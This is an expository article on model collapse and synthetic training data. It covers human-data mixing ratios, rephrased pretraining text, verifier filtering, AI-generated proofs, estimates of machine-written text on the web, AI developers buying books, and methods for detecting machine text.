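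A simple calculation can fill part of this gap if we assume, as in the earlier analysis of rare items, that each model copies the frequencies in its training data exactly. Under replacement, an item with one copy in the human data has a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. Under accumulation, it always survives because its original copy stays in the pool. Its frequency still changes, but as with the regression weights, the n-th batch shifts it by only 1/n of that batch's sampling error. For an item with λ original copies, the typical total shift is about 80%/√λ of its starting frequency, which is 80% for an item with one copy and 8% for an item with a hundred.

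Keeping an item in the pool does not guarantee that a model will learn it. After ten generations of equal size, the human data is only a tenth of the pool, and a model with limited storage may not retain something that appears there only once. The missing glasses suggest that this can happen. A developer may also be unable to afford training on the entire pool. If each generation trains on a random subset of fixed size, a human document has only a 10% chance of being chosen in the tenth generation. *Collapse or Thrive* tested this design and found that performance on real data declined slowly instead of collapsing.

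Schaeffer and colleagues also judged how well published experiments match the way leading companies train models. They think realistic studies should include growing computing power, larger and better-filtered datasets over time, synthetic data that accumulates alongside real data, and a falling share of real data. Giving more weight to studies that meet these conditions, they predict that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit. They expect models to lose some of the tail, but say that nobody knows how much or how fast.

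Their criticism of replacement is persuasive when applied to the web. But several of them also worked on the accumulation experiments, so they were partly judging their own results, and they concede that others might choose different conditions. Keeping old data in the pool also doesn't guarantee that a model trains on it. A developer who keeps every old page but selects mostly recent ones for training is closer to replacement than one who trains on the whole pool.

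### How much human data is enough

Fresh human data in every generation gives stronger protection than an old stock, and the amount required depends on how much error is acceptable. Dohmatob and colleagues analyzed a loop in which each generation trains on a mixture of human examples and output from the latest model. If the synthetic share is p and the training set is large, the error eventually settles at about

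E/(1 − p²),

where E is the error from training on the same number of purely human examples.

| Human share | Final error, compared with all-human data |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times |
| 1% | 50 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times |

Any fixed share of human data above zero keeps the error finite, so a tiny share is enough to prevent collapse under the third definition. A model nearly as good as one trained entirely on human data needs a larger share.

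Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, covered research suggesting that even tiny amounts of human data may keep AI models from degrading. *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* (2026) presents a paper in *Physical Review Letters* on how to prevent collapse. A little human data could plausibly prevent collapse in simple statistical models, as the table illustrates. But here too, preventing unlimited decline does not ensure that quality is preserved. According to Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* concludes that training mainly on AI output may slowly erode performance, and it describes a strategy that can contain the effect.

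The formula for mixtures also assumes that each generation's errors are independent, which requires new human examples for each generation. Dohmatob and colleagues point out that the supply of human data must grow at least as fast as the supply of synthetic data, and that developers must be able to tell the two apart. In their simulations, training on the mixture gave worse results than training on the human portion alone.

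Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, asked how much human data would guarantee stability for a model that chooses among a fixed list of n outcomes. In each round, a pool of training data receives new human data and new model output in a constant ratio μ. If θ is the model's distribution, θ₀ the human distribution and τ(θ) the model's distribution after temperature has changed it, then over many rounds the model approximately follows

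dθ/dt = τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε.

The first difference pulls the model toward its own output, the second pulls it toward human data, and ε stands for imperfect training. If training is perfect, the model comes to rest where

θ = (τ(θ) + μθ₀)/(1 + μ).

For the textbook's four continuations of "So long and thanks for" and a temperature of 0.5, this equation gives:

| Human data per unit of synthetic data | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
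| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original distribution | 44% | 33% | 15% | 8% |
| 10 | 46% | 33% | 14% | 7% |
| 1 | 67% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 3% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Human data keeps every option from disappearing here. An option's probability cannot fall below its original probability multiplied by the human fraction of the new data. If half the data is human, "that" cannot fall below 4%, half its original 8%. But with little human data, an option can survive and still be too rare for most users to encounter.

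Marchi and colleagues proved a much stricter condition for guaranteed stability. Leaving out smaller terms, μ must be at least

2/(τ₀δθₘᵢₙ),

where τ₀ is the temperature, δ the smallest probability in the human distribution and θₘᵢₙ the smallest at the resting point. In the four-word example, this comes to about 625 units of human data for every synthetic one. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens at a temperature of 1, it is at least 5 billion.

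No developer could meet such a requirement, but a model that fails to meet it won't necessarily collapse. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, and the four-word model stabilizes with a ratio of 1. Marchi and colleagues' proof shows that their method needs more human data to guarantee a stricter kind of accuracy. It does not establish their broader conclusion that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

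The stricter standard is worthwhile in itself because earlier work measured the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities, which becomes misleading when the lists are long. Suppose one model spreads its probability evenly over half of 50,000 tokens and another spreads it evenly over the other half. They never produce the same token, but the straight-line distance between them is only about 0.009. Marchi and colleagues use the Fisher-Rao distance, which is the angle between the square roots of the two lists. For these models it is 90 degrees, the largest possible value, however long the lists are. A model could therefore satisfy a guarantee based on straight-line distance even after losing most of the human distribution.

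### What an old stock of human data cannot supply

Schaeffer and colleagues mention setting human data aside for future use, and say that leading companies have already collected enough that no extra work is needed. Such an archive would protect models against drifting away from what people had written when it was collected. It would not cover later laws, scientific results or changes in what people think.

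The theories leave out this problem because they assume that the truth the models are meant to learn never changes. The regression analysis measures every model against the same weights w\*, and Marchi and colleagues draw new human samples in each round from a fixed distribution. If the true weights change while the pool receives only synthetic data, the models remain centered on the old weights. If unpredictable changes in the world added 0.02 to the expected error per generation, in the units of the first table, then after nine generations they would contribute more error than recursive training ever can under accumulation.

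Adding new human data solves only part of the problem if developers keep everything and weight it equally. Suppose a pool contains ten equal yearly batches of human text, each batch mentions a particular fact equally often, and that fact changed just before the last batch. Then nine tenths of the statements about it are out of date, even with no synthetic text in the pool. Model output can make the imbalance worse by repeating the old version, as it did in Le's experiment with fictional people who moved to new cities. Developers therefore need dates and sources for their human data as well as a large quantity of it, because the older text that best preserves rare knowledge can also outweigh the newest text.

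## Can machine-written training data add knowledge?

In the regression theory of accumulation, synthetic data is harmless at best, because it repeats the errors of the human sample behind it. Developers still produce huge amounts of it. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) report in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that the makers of the Nemotron-CC dataset rephrased two trillion tokens. Developers do this because they have already collected most of the useful text on the web, and because they want more worked solutions and cleaner pages.

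### Four kinds of deliberate synthetic data

In rephrasing, a model rewrites a web page, perhaps as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. The page can contain facts that the model's weights do not. When a model generates a textbook, it receives only a topic or a few keywords, so the book will omit or misstate any fact missing from the model's weights.

Distillation, the training of a student model on a teacher model's answers, can give the student a lot of new knowledge, but only knowledge the teacher already has. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from explanations written by GPT-4.

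Developers can also have a model attempt many problems and keep only the solutions that pass a check. The check contributes something that the model's text does not. Du and colleagues describe STaR, an early system of this kind, which generated chains of reasoning for mathematical problems, discarded those that failed, and trained on the rest.

### Rephrased pages and generated textbooks

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared rephrased pages and generated textbooks with ordinary web text, taken from Common Crawl without quality filtering. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrote some of the pages, either in clear, Wikipedia-like English or as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters on topics drawn from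 the same pages. The researchers then measured each trained model's cross-entropy on 15 other collections of text.

Rephrased text alone was no better than web text. But with large training sets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same cross-entropy five to ten times faster than web text alone. In a finer search, the best share of Wikipedia-style text was about 30%. The best share of question-and-answer text fell from about 50% toward 30% as models and datasets grew.

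Machine-written textbooks did worse than rephrased text. Models trained entirely or two-thirds on textbooks had notably higher cross-entropy than models trained on web text. Models trained on one-third textbooks overtook the web-text models after about 20 billion tokens, but this advantage seemed to shrink in larger models. In small experiments, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%. Kang and colleagues consider the textbook results largely consistent with theories of model collapse, and the rephrasing results as evidence against the claim that all synthetic data is harmful.

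They also estimated how far each kind of data could take a model. They fitted the cross-entropy L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens to the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where E is what would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Dohmatob and colleagues' theory of strong collapse implies that synthetic data should raise this floor, but the estimated floor was lower for every mixture than for web text alone. The estimate deserves little weight, however. It also gives textbooks alone a lower floor than web text, although they did clearly worse in the actual experiments.

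The comparison with unfiltered web pages probably overstates the benefit of rephrasing, because rephrasing removes clutter and bad writing. A developer who starts with well-filtered text may gain less. The synthetic text also had a slightly narrower vocabulary than Common Crawl. Models trained on the mixtures still had lower average cross-entropy, but this average is weak evidence about what happened to rare words and facts.

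### Why the format matters

Niklaus and colleagues used a stronger baseline, a curated web collection called DCLM. In their main experiments, they trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens each and averaged each model's scores across 12 tests. Training on DCLM produced an average of 13.77 out of 100, which is low because the models were small and briefly trained.

Researchers had Gemma 3, a 1-billion-parameter Google model, rewrite educational web pages in four formats. They trained models on either the rewritten text alone or an equal mix of rewritten and original text.

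| Format | Synthetic only | Half synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The mixture scored higher every time, although the difference for mathematical problems was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Human text helped mainly on tests of everyday language and common sense. All four synthetic-only models beat the score of 11.82 from a model trained on the same kind of educational page in its original form.

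Niklaus and colleagues found that the best share of synthetic data was between 60% and 80%, at least twice what Kang and colleagues found. A likely reason is that Kang and colleagues tested how well models predicted ordinary prose, while Niklaus and colleagues used tests made up largely of questions, which resemble the rewritten formats. Training on text in table form raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training data with data that merely matches the format of the tests.

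Larger generators helped little. Training on mathematical problems written by the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 gave a score of 14.76, lower than the 15.31 from the 1-billion-parameter version. Kang and colleagues likewise found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote better training text than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain. If students benefited mainly from facts in the generator's weights, larger generators should have helped more, because they store more facts. The main benefit therefore seems to come from presenting the content of a page in a form that is easier to learn.

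Variety in the generated text also mattered. When asked for mathematical problems with solutions, Qwen 3 included both parts in all 1,000 outputs that the researchers examined, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68%. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. In a sample of 10,000 outputs from each model, 7,619 of Qwen 3's opened with the same label, while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. Niklaus and colleagues call this uniformity template collapse. It may not explain the whole difference in performance, since SmolLM2's developers had specifically trained it to rewrite text.

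Neither group had its new models write training data for another generation, so the results do not show what happens when the process repeats. Rephrasing should be safer than a closed loop if developers return to the original human pages each time, because the generator can then read details that its weights have lost. Rephrasing the previous round's rewrites would remove that protection.

### How computation can make structure learnable

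The data-processing inequality still applies to all this text, so a rewritten page cannot contain more information about the world than the original page and the generator contain together. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) accept this but argue that the inequality assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. A real learner may be unable to work out what its data implies.

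The main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to study. The rules of chess and the training method fit into a short program. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out from that program everything AlphaZero would learn, so the trained network would give them no new information. Everyone else has too little computing power to do this, so they could learn from the network how to play chess at a superhuman level.

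Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to a time limit T. Given data X, they consider every program P that can make its predictions within the limit, and choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The length of the program, |P|, is the number of bits needed to describe the patterns it uses, and the other term is the cross-entropy of its predictions. For the best program, |P| is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The remaining bits look random to that learner. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity because no program can predict them, and an endless repetition of 01 has little because a tiny program predicts it perfectly.

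To test the idea, the researchers used cellular automata, in which every cell in a row is on or off, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. They applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the models learned almost immediately. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power. The programs that generate the three kinds of data are almost the same length, but only rule 54 gave the models much structure to learn.

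A small piece of mathematics illustrates the same point. Suppose a learner knows the rules of arithmetic but can perform only 20 operations per question. It cannot add the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one by one, because that takes 999 additions. Someone with more time can use the rules to prove that

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

The formula n(n + 1)/2 for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is correct for n = 1. If it is correct for some n, adding the next number gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is the same formula for n + 1. It is therefore correct for every positive whole number. A learner that trains on this theorem can find the sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, which is 500,500, in three operations. The theorem adds no information in Shannon's sense, since it follows from rules the learner already knew, but it lets the learner answer a whole class of questions.

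Finzi and colleagues' proof about this objection supports only part of their argument. They prove that a fixed calculation can increase apparent randomness by turning a short random input into a long output that looks almost completely random to any fast program. Their evidence for an increase in learnable structure comes from experiments like the one with cellular automata, and their two ways of estimating epiplexity often differ several-fold.

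Epiplexity also does not measure truth. A textbook that consistently taught a false rule of arithmetic could contain as much learnable structure as a correct one.

### What a checker adds

Calculation produces useful training data only if the results are correct, so developers use verifiers. Suppose a model writes 10,000 solutions and 30% are correct. A verifier accepts 95% of the correct solutions and 10% of the incorrect ones. It keeps 2,850 correct solutions and 700 incorrect ones, so about 80% of the accepted set is correct.

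In general, if a share p of the solutions is right, and the checker accepts a share s of the right ones and f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted solutions that are right is

ps/(ps + (1 − p)f).

Each check multiplies the ratio of right to wrong solutions by s/f, which is 9.5 here. If a second checker has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, 97% of the solutions that pass both checks are right.

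There are about 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether a given solution is right, and one verdict from this checker removes about 0.52 bits. Some of that information may come from the world, as when a person writes a test or a laboratory measures a result. A proof checker has no such access to the world, but it contributes reliable computation that the model may be unable to do by itself.

These calculations fail when the generator and the checker make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the 7,000 wrong solutions contain random slips and the other half rest on a misconception. An independent checker would accept 10% of each. A checker that shares the misconception would accept 95% of the solutions based on it, the same rate as for correct solutions.

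| Stage | Right | Random slips | Misconception | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before checking | 3,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 30% |
| One independent check | 2,850 | 350 | 350 | 80% |
| Two independent checks | 2,708 | 35 | 35 | 97% |
| One check with the shared misconception | 2,850 | 350 | 3,325 | 44% |
| Two checks with the shared misconception | 2,708 | 35 | 3,159 | 46% |

Further checks of this kind can never raise the share above about 46%. They also make the misconception more common, since it accounts for 35% of the original solutions but 51% of those that pass the biased check. A model trained on the filtered set would therefore learn the misconception more thoroughly than one trained on all the solutions.

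A second model is a weak checker if it learned the same errors from the same web pages. An independent checker can also test the wrong thing, as the compilation filter did in the experiments on code models.

### Learning from success and failure

Reinforcement learning uses the verdicts more directly. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the checker gives each a reward, and the training program makes the choices in successful attempts more probable. In a simple version, each attempt's weight is its reward minus the group's average. If three of ten attempts pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, each success has a weight of +0.7 and each failure has a weight of −0.3. The improved model makes the next attempts, so it can build on methods it has just found.

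If all ten attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. More attempts can help, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries on average has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. If it does, the checker picks out a solution that the model would rarely produce on a single try.

Checking a model's solutions for correctness does not by itself preserve variety. Suppose a model solves 59% of easy problems and 1% of hard ones, and tries equal numbers of both. Its overall success rate is 30%, but 98% of its correct solutions are to easy problems. Even with a perfect checker, the next model's training data would therefore contain very few hard examples, unless the developer has the model make extra attempts at hard problems or limits the number of solutions kept for each problem.

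### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that this kind of search can produce something new. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls the conjecture a central algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the most famous open question about the limits of efficient computation.

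The conjecture concerns two similar calculations on a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both combine every product that takes one number from each row and column. A grid with 20 rows has about 2.4 quintillion such products, but the determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand operations. The new theorem shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications.

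Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to a constant times (log n)^(4/3), where n is the number of rows. A fixed power nᵏ equals 2 raised to k log₂ n, which grows more slowly, so no fixed power of n is enough. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Lance Fortnow, who made the comparison with orange juice concentrate, explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's argument uses essentially no algebraic geometry, which was the main tool of a well-known research program aimed at the same question.

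Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal argument. This makes approximate recall an unlikely explanation. If a proof has 10,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it gets the whole proof right only about once in 22,000 attempts. The training data also contained no finished proof to copy.

The proofs combine known methods in a new way to settle a question after more than four decades, and that is new knowledge. Both end with diagonalization, for example, which Aaronson calls the oldest trick in the book, but human mathematicians also build on known methods. According to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, told *New Scientist* that the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

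Another result from the same autumn goes against the literature the models learned from. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) covers OpenAI's proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that every method of solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, takes time that grows exponentially with n. Researchers had derived many other results by assuming it was true, so a model that only averaged what it had read would probably not have refuted it.

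These successes depended on discarding failures. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that OpenAI's system solved 372 major open problems in one release, but fewer than 10% of those it tried. The results don't show that the models remembered isolated facts better, or how much synthetic training data contributed to their ability. But they do establish that a machine-written text can contain a theorem no person had proved, and a later model can learn that theorem from it.

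Lean, a proof checker, tests whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones, not whether the explanation is clear or the citations are fair to earlier work. One of the 372 results is a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years trying to prove it. In messages that Aaronson, her husband, quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she described the AI's proof as relying on a "completely new bizarre code". The proof has a Lean certificate, but Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and its citations often irrelevant and confusing.

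There is rarely a reliable way to check answers to questions of meaning, taste and history. An archive may confirm the date of a letter, but no program can certify what the writer meant by an ambiguous sentence or whether a new translation of it is good. Developers can have people judge the answers, which is slow and expensive, or use another model, which may have learned the same misreadings from the same text.

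## How much machine-written text reaches new models, and has it harmed them?

Developers decide how much synthetic text to deliberately add to their training data, but crawled web pages bring in more. Researchers can now estimate how much of the web is machine-written. How much of that text ends up in training data is harder to determine, because developers publish little about how they select and weight their sources.

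### Two measurements of the web

Bestvater and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of the 49 snapshots Common Crawl made between January 2021 and July 2026. A detection model called Open Pangram gave each page a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-written). The researchers counted every page that scored at least 0.2, so their totals include pages that a person wrote and a model then edited.

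Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 10% of the July 2026 pages, but many pages in that sample are older than ChatGPT. Among pages published after its release, the figure was 35%. The 35% figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which make up 10% to 15% of each sample. The researchers warn that these pages are not a random selection. News stories and blog posts probably carry dates more often than shop listings do.

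The share also varied by type of site, as Bestvater and colleagues show with these percentages of flagged pages:

| Period | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2022 | 1.08% | 0.68% | 0.51% | 0.39% |
| First half of 2026 | 9.35% | 4.59% | 1.03% | 0.76% |

The first row predates ChatGPT. The researchers think Open Pangram wrongly flagged most of those pages, because a stronger commercial detector flagged very few from that period. An error of this size hardly affects the overall result. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human pages and misses no machine-written ones, a measured 10% means the true share is about 9%. The error matters more for university and government pages. The .edu figure has only doubled since 2022, and the .gov figure for 2026 is about five pages out of 669.

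Bestvater and colleagues also ran 62,370 pages through the commercial detector Pangram 3.3, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. Because humans wrote most of the pages, two detectors that flagged pages at random would already agree about 90% of the time, so 96% is less impressive than it sounds. If both detectors flagged the same number of pages, they agreed on slightly less than half of the pages that either one flagged. The totals are therefore more trustworthy than the verdicts on single pages, which developers need in order to remove machine-written text.

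Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, measured new websites instead of the whole web. They took 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025, and retrieved the oldest archived copy of each page. They tested the longest paragraph on each page if it had at least 100 words. The share of these paragraphs that a commercial Pangram detector classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted rose from zero before ChatGPT to about 35% by mid-2025.

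Dolezal and colleagues chose this detector after comparing four. It made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words, but they tested it on only 20 human-written and 20 machine-written texts at each length. A detector that was wrong 1% of the time would still make no mistakes on 40 texts about two times in three.

The two figures of 35% support each other less than they seem to, because both depend on detectors from the same company and they describe different things about a year apart. According to Search Engine Journal, the marketing firm Graphite estimated that 49.9% of new English-language articles were mainly AI-generated in the first quarter of 2026. This estimate is higher but doesn't contradict the other two, because articles are a narrower category than web pages. Together, the three estimates suggest that machines write or edit a third or more of new text in some large parts of the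 web, but a much smaller share of everything online.

### What changed as machine text spread

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about the effects of AI text. For each month, they calculated the AI share and a measure of the supposed effect, then checked whether the two rose or fell together. The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real relationship.

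| Measure | Predicted change | Correlation with AI share | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of meaning between pages | Rise | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Share of pages with a positive tone | Rise | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Share of factual claims that are false | Rise | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Links to other sites | Fall | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Padding and repetition | Rise | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Similarity of style between pages | Rise | 0.24 | 0.17 |

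Only the first two results are statistically significant. In a survey of US adults, agreement with the six beliefs ranged from 61% to 83% and was highest for the belief that writing styles are becoming uniform.

The result for accuracy rests on little data. Fifty people checked claims from five articles each, or fewer than eight articles a month, so they could easily have missed a moderate rise in errors. The result for style is also uncertain, because with 33 months of data a measured correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.5. The measure of style is also crude, since it counts how many three-character sequences two pages share.

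The two significant correlations do not prove that AI text caused the changes. The AI share rose steadily, so anything else that rose in those years, such as the number of marketing sites, would correlate with it. Neighboring months also tend to resemble each other, which makes the p-values smaller than they should be.

Comparing AI pages directly with other pages is more informative because it does not depend on a trend over time. The average similarity between AI pages was 0.070, against 0.053 for other pages, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The average positive-tone score was 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the rest. These gaps could reflect what people use AI for. Product descriptions, for example, are cheerful and alike no matter who writes them. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare human and machine-written pages with the same subject and purpose.

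### From the web to the training set

Developers filter the web text that Common Crawl collects before training on it, and some selection happens even before the crawl. Yarin Gal, one of the researchers behind the 2024 OPT-125m experiment, told Communications of the ACM that people do not post everything their chatbot writes and tend to leave out what is false or senseless. The machine-written text that reaches the web is therefore better than the unfiltered output that most laboratory experiments feed back into models.

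Developers then apply their own filters. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) lists the rules used for Dolma, an open training collection. They discard a page if, for example, duplicated lines hold more than 30% of its characters or more than 90% of its lines begin with a bullet point. Rules like these catch broken pages and spam, but a fluent article by a current chatbot passes all of them.

Even obvious nonsense sometimes gets into training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) follows the output of Nepenthes, a tool that website owners use to trap crawlers in an endless maze of junk pages. A far simpler program than a language model generates the text. One sample sentence runs together a baseball team, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas. One maze page ended up in FineWeb, a large public training collection built from Common Crawl. The language filter rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence.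 In a reconstruction of the FineWeb filters, 3% of the archived maze pages survived. The filters removed the others for their surface features and could not detect whether the content made sense.

Some filters may even favor machine-written text. Many developers train a small classifier to rate the quality of pages and keep the highest-rated ones. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of French and English models, examines one classifier whose examples of good text included synthetic instructions. That classifier may give higher ratings to a short question followed by a direct answer and brief reasoning, a format common in chatbot writing.

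Developers also remove duplicates. This eliminates a machine-written page that a spammer has copied to a thousand sites, but a thousand differently worded versions of it can all survive. Finally, developers decide how heavily to weight each source. If m is the machine-written share of the crawled pages, r is how often the filters keep a machine-written page relative to a human one, and w is the web's share of the training tokens, then unintended machine text makes up

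w × rm/(rm + 1 − m)

of the training data, assuming that pages are equally long and the other sources contain none. Suppose that half the tokens come from the web. If 10% of the crawled pages are machine-written and the filters keep them half as often as human pages, the result is 2.6%. If the developer uses only recent pages, of which 35% are machine-written, and the filters keep those twice as often, it is 26%. Both sets of choices are plausible, and the published surveys of the web cannot settle which is closer to the truth for any given model.

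Developers can lower the share of machine-written text further by using older crawls, since Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008. They cannot rely on older crawls alone if they want current knowledge.

### What developers disclose and what they buy

An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company trains its Claude models on public web data, commercially acquired datasets and data it generates itself (Sataua, 2026, *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam…'*). The statement gives no proportions. During a copyright lawsuit, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing the composition of several training mixes, then took it back in April 2025.

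That detail comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), which is also the best source on how AI companies acquire books. In early 2024, Anthropic hired someone who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to obtain "all the books in the world". The company spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often used copies. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic's engineers then chose parts of this library for training and tested how more, fewer or different books affected the models. Two models each used only a fraction of the scanned books.

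In its order, the court says Anthropic valued books so highly for the quality of their writing. The company wanted well-organized facts and analysis, and prose that "an editor would approve of". The court does not say that Anthropic was looking for text free of machine writing.

Reports from 2026 offer weaker evidence of that second motive. In July, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* described an offer by ISBNdb, a book database company, to find printed books for AI developers, which it promoted as free of AI text. 404 Media later reported that ISBNdb had withdrawn the offer nine days after the article, saying that the page had been a test of market interest and that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book. A company called 2077AI asked Dutch booksellers for 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021. Those dates would fit a search for recent expertise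 from just before ChatGPT, but the company did not answer Fortune's questions about its purpose.

The best-supported of the 2026 reports concerns Amazon. A bookseller agreed to hide a tracking device in an anonymous order of about 1,000 books, and Maiberg (2026) followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas in *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*. Employees there described cutting off bindings and scanning the pages. Amazon confirmed, and repeated to City AM, that it buys books to develop and improve its products, but its statement does not mention AI training. The buyer is unknown for most of the other large orders. The Atlantic's *Someone Is Mysteriously Snapping Up Used Books Around the World* (2026) concludes that AI companies are very possibly behind them but that nobody can be certain.

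Books cannot replace the web in quantity. At 100,000 tokens each, three million books hold 300 billion tokens, or 2% of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. A developer can increase the books' influence by training on them several times. But books printed before late 2022 contain nothing about what happened afterwards, so developers still need a source of newer human writing.

### Telling human text from machine text

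Detectors such as Pangram learn to distinguish machine-written from human-written text using examples of both. Simple lists of telltale signs are less reliable because the signs change. In the pages that Bestvater and colleagues could date to after ChatGPT's release, em dashes became twice as frequent between early 2024 and early 2026, while the frequency of words typical of AI, such as "pivotal" and "tapestry", hardly changed. People may also pick up these habits in their own writing.

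A developer deciding whether to use a large collection may not need a verdict on every page. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose to score the collection as a whole with three measurements. The first is how varied the vocabulary is, and the second is how sharply the frequency of phrases falls off toward the rare ones. For the third, three small language models each calculate how predictable a text is, because such models tend to disagree less about machine-written text than about human text. If f is the list of three results, the score is

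s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where μ is the average result for text known to be human and Σ describes how the three measurements vary together in such text. The score is high when a collection lies far outside the normal range for human writing.

Myakala and colleagues aimed to flag no more than 5% of clean samples, but with their first method of setting the threshold, they flagged 21% of the legal, clinical and encyclopedic ones. Such writing is repetitive by nature. Choosing the threshold with a separate set of clean samples lowered the rate to between 4% and 7% in every field. However, the researchers produced most of these "human" samples from templates, so the method's error rate on real contracts and medical notes is still unknown.

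The detection test was also small, with 12 documents of each kind. A machine-written document scored higher than a human one 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the generator. The largest generator had 135 million parameters, and text from a current model would probably be harder to recognize. Computing time is another obstacle. On ordinary processors, the three small models need 3,674 to 7,047 hours per billion tokens, or 37 to 70 million hours for 10 trillion tokens. Graphics processors and a quick first screening would reduce this considerably.

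A filter meant to protect rare kinds of human writing can remove some of them if its detector mistakes formulaic or unusual human text for machine output. The detector's average error rate will not show this, because the affected kinds of text are rare.

Watermarks avoid some of this guesswork. In a typical scheme, the generating program uses a secret rule to split the vocabulary in half before each token and slightly favors one half. In ordinary text, about 200 of every 400 tokens come from the favored halves. Chance would produce 260 only about once in a billion times, so anyone who knows the rule can identify such a text with great confidence, though readers won't notice the watermark. But the method works only for models whose developers use it, and anyone running an open model can switch it off. Rewriting the text with another model also weakens the watermark by replacing most of the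 tokens. Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks easy to circumvent and doubt that laws requiring them will be enough.

One proposal is to certify human text instead, with cryptographic records like those of C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. A signature can prove who published a text and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer could still have pasted the text from a chatbot.

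Dated archives are the simplest way to be confident that text was written by people. Someone can put a false date on a web page, but a copy that Common Crawl made in 2019 preserves what the page contained that year. Such copies still include some machine-written text, since spam generators and machine translation are older than ChatGPT. The other methods also depend on these archives, because SynthSentry needs a sample of text from before the spread of generative AI as its reference for human writing. As language changes, that sample will become a poorer guide to how people currently write.

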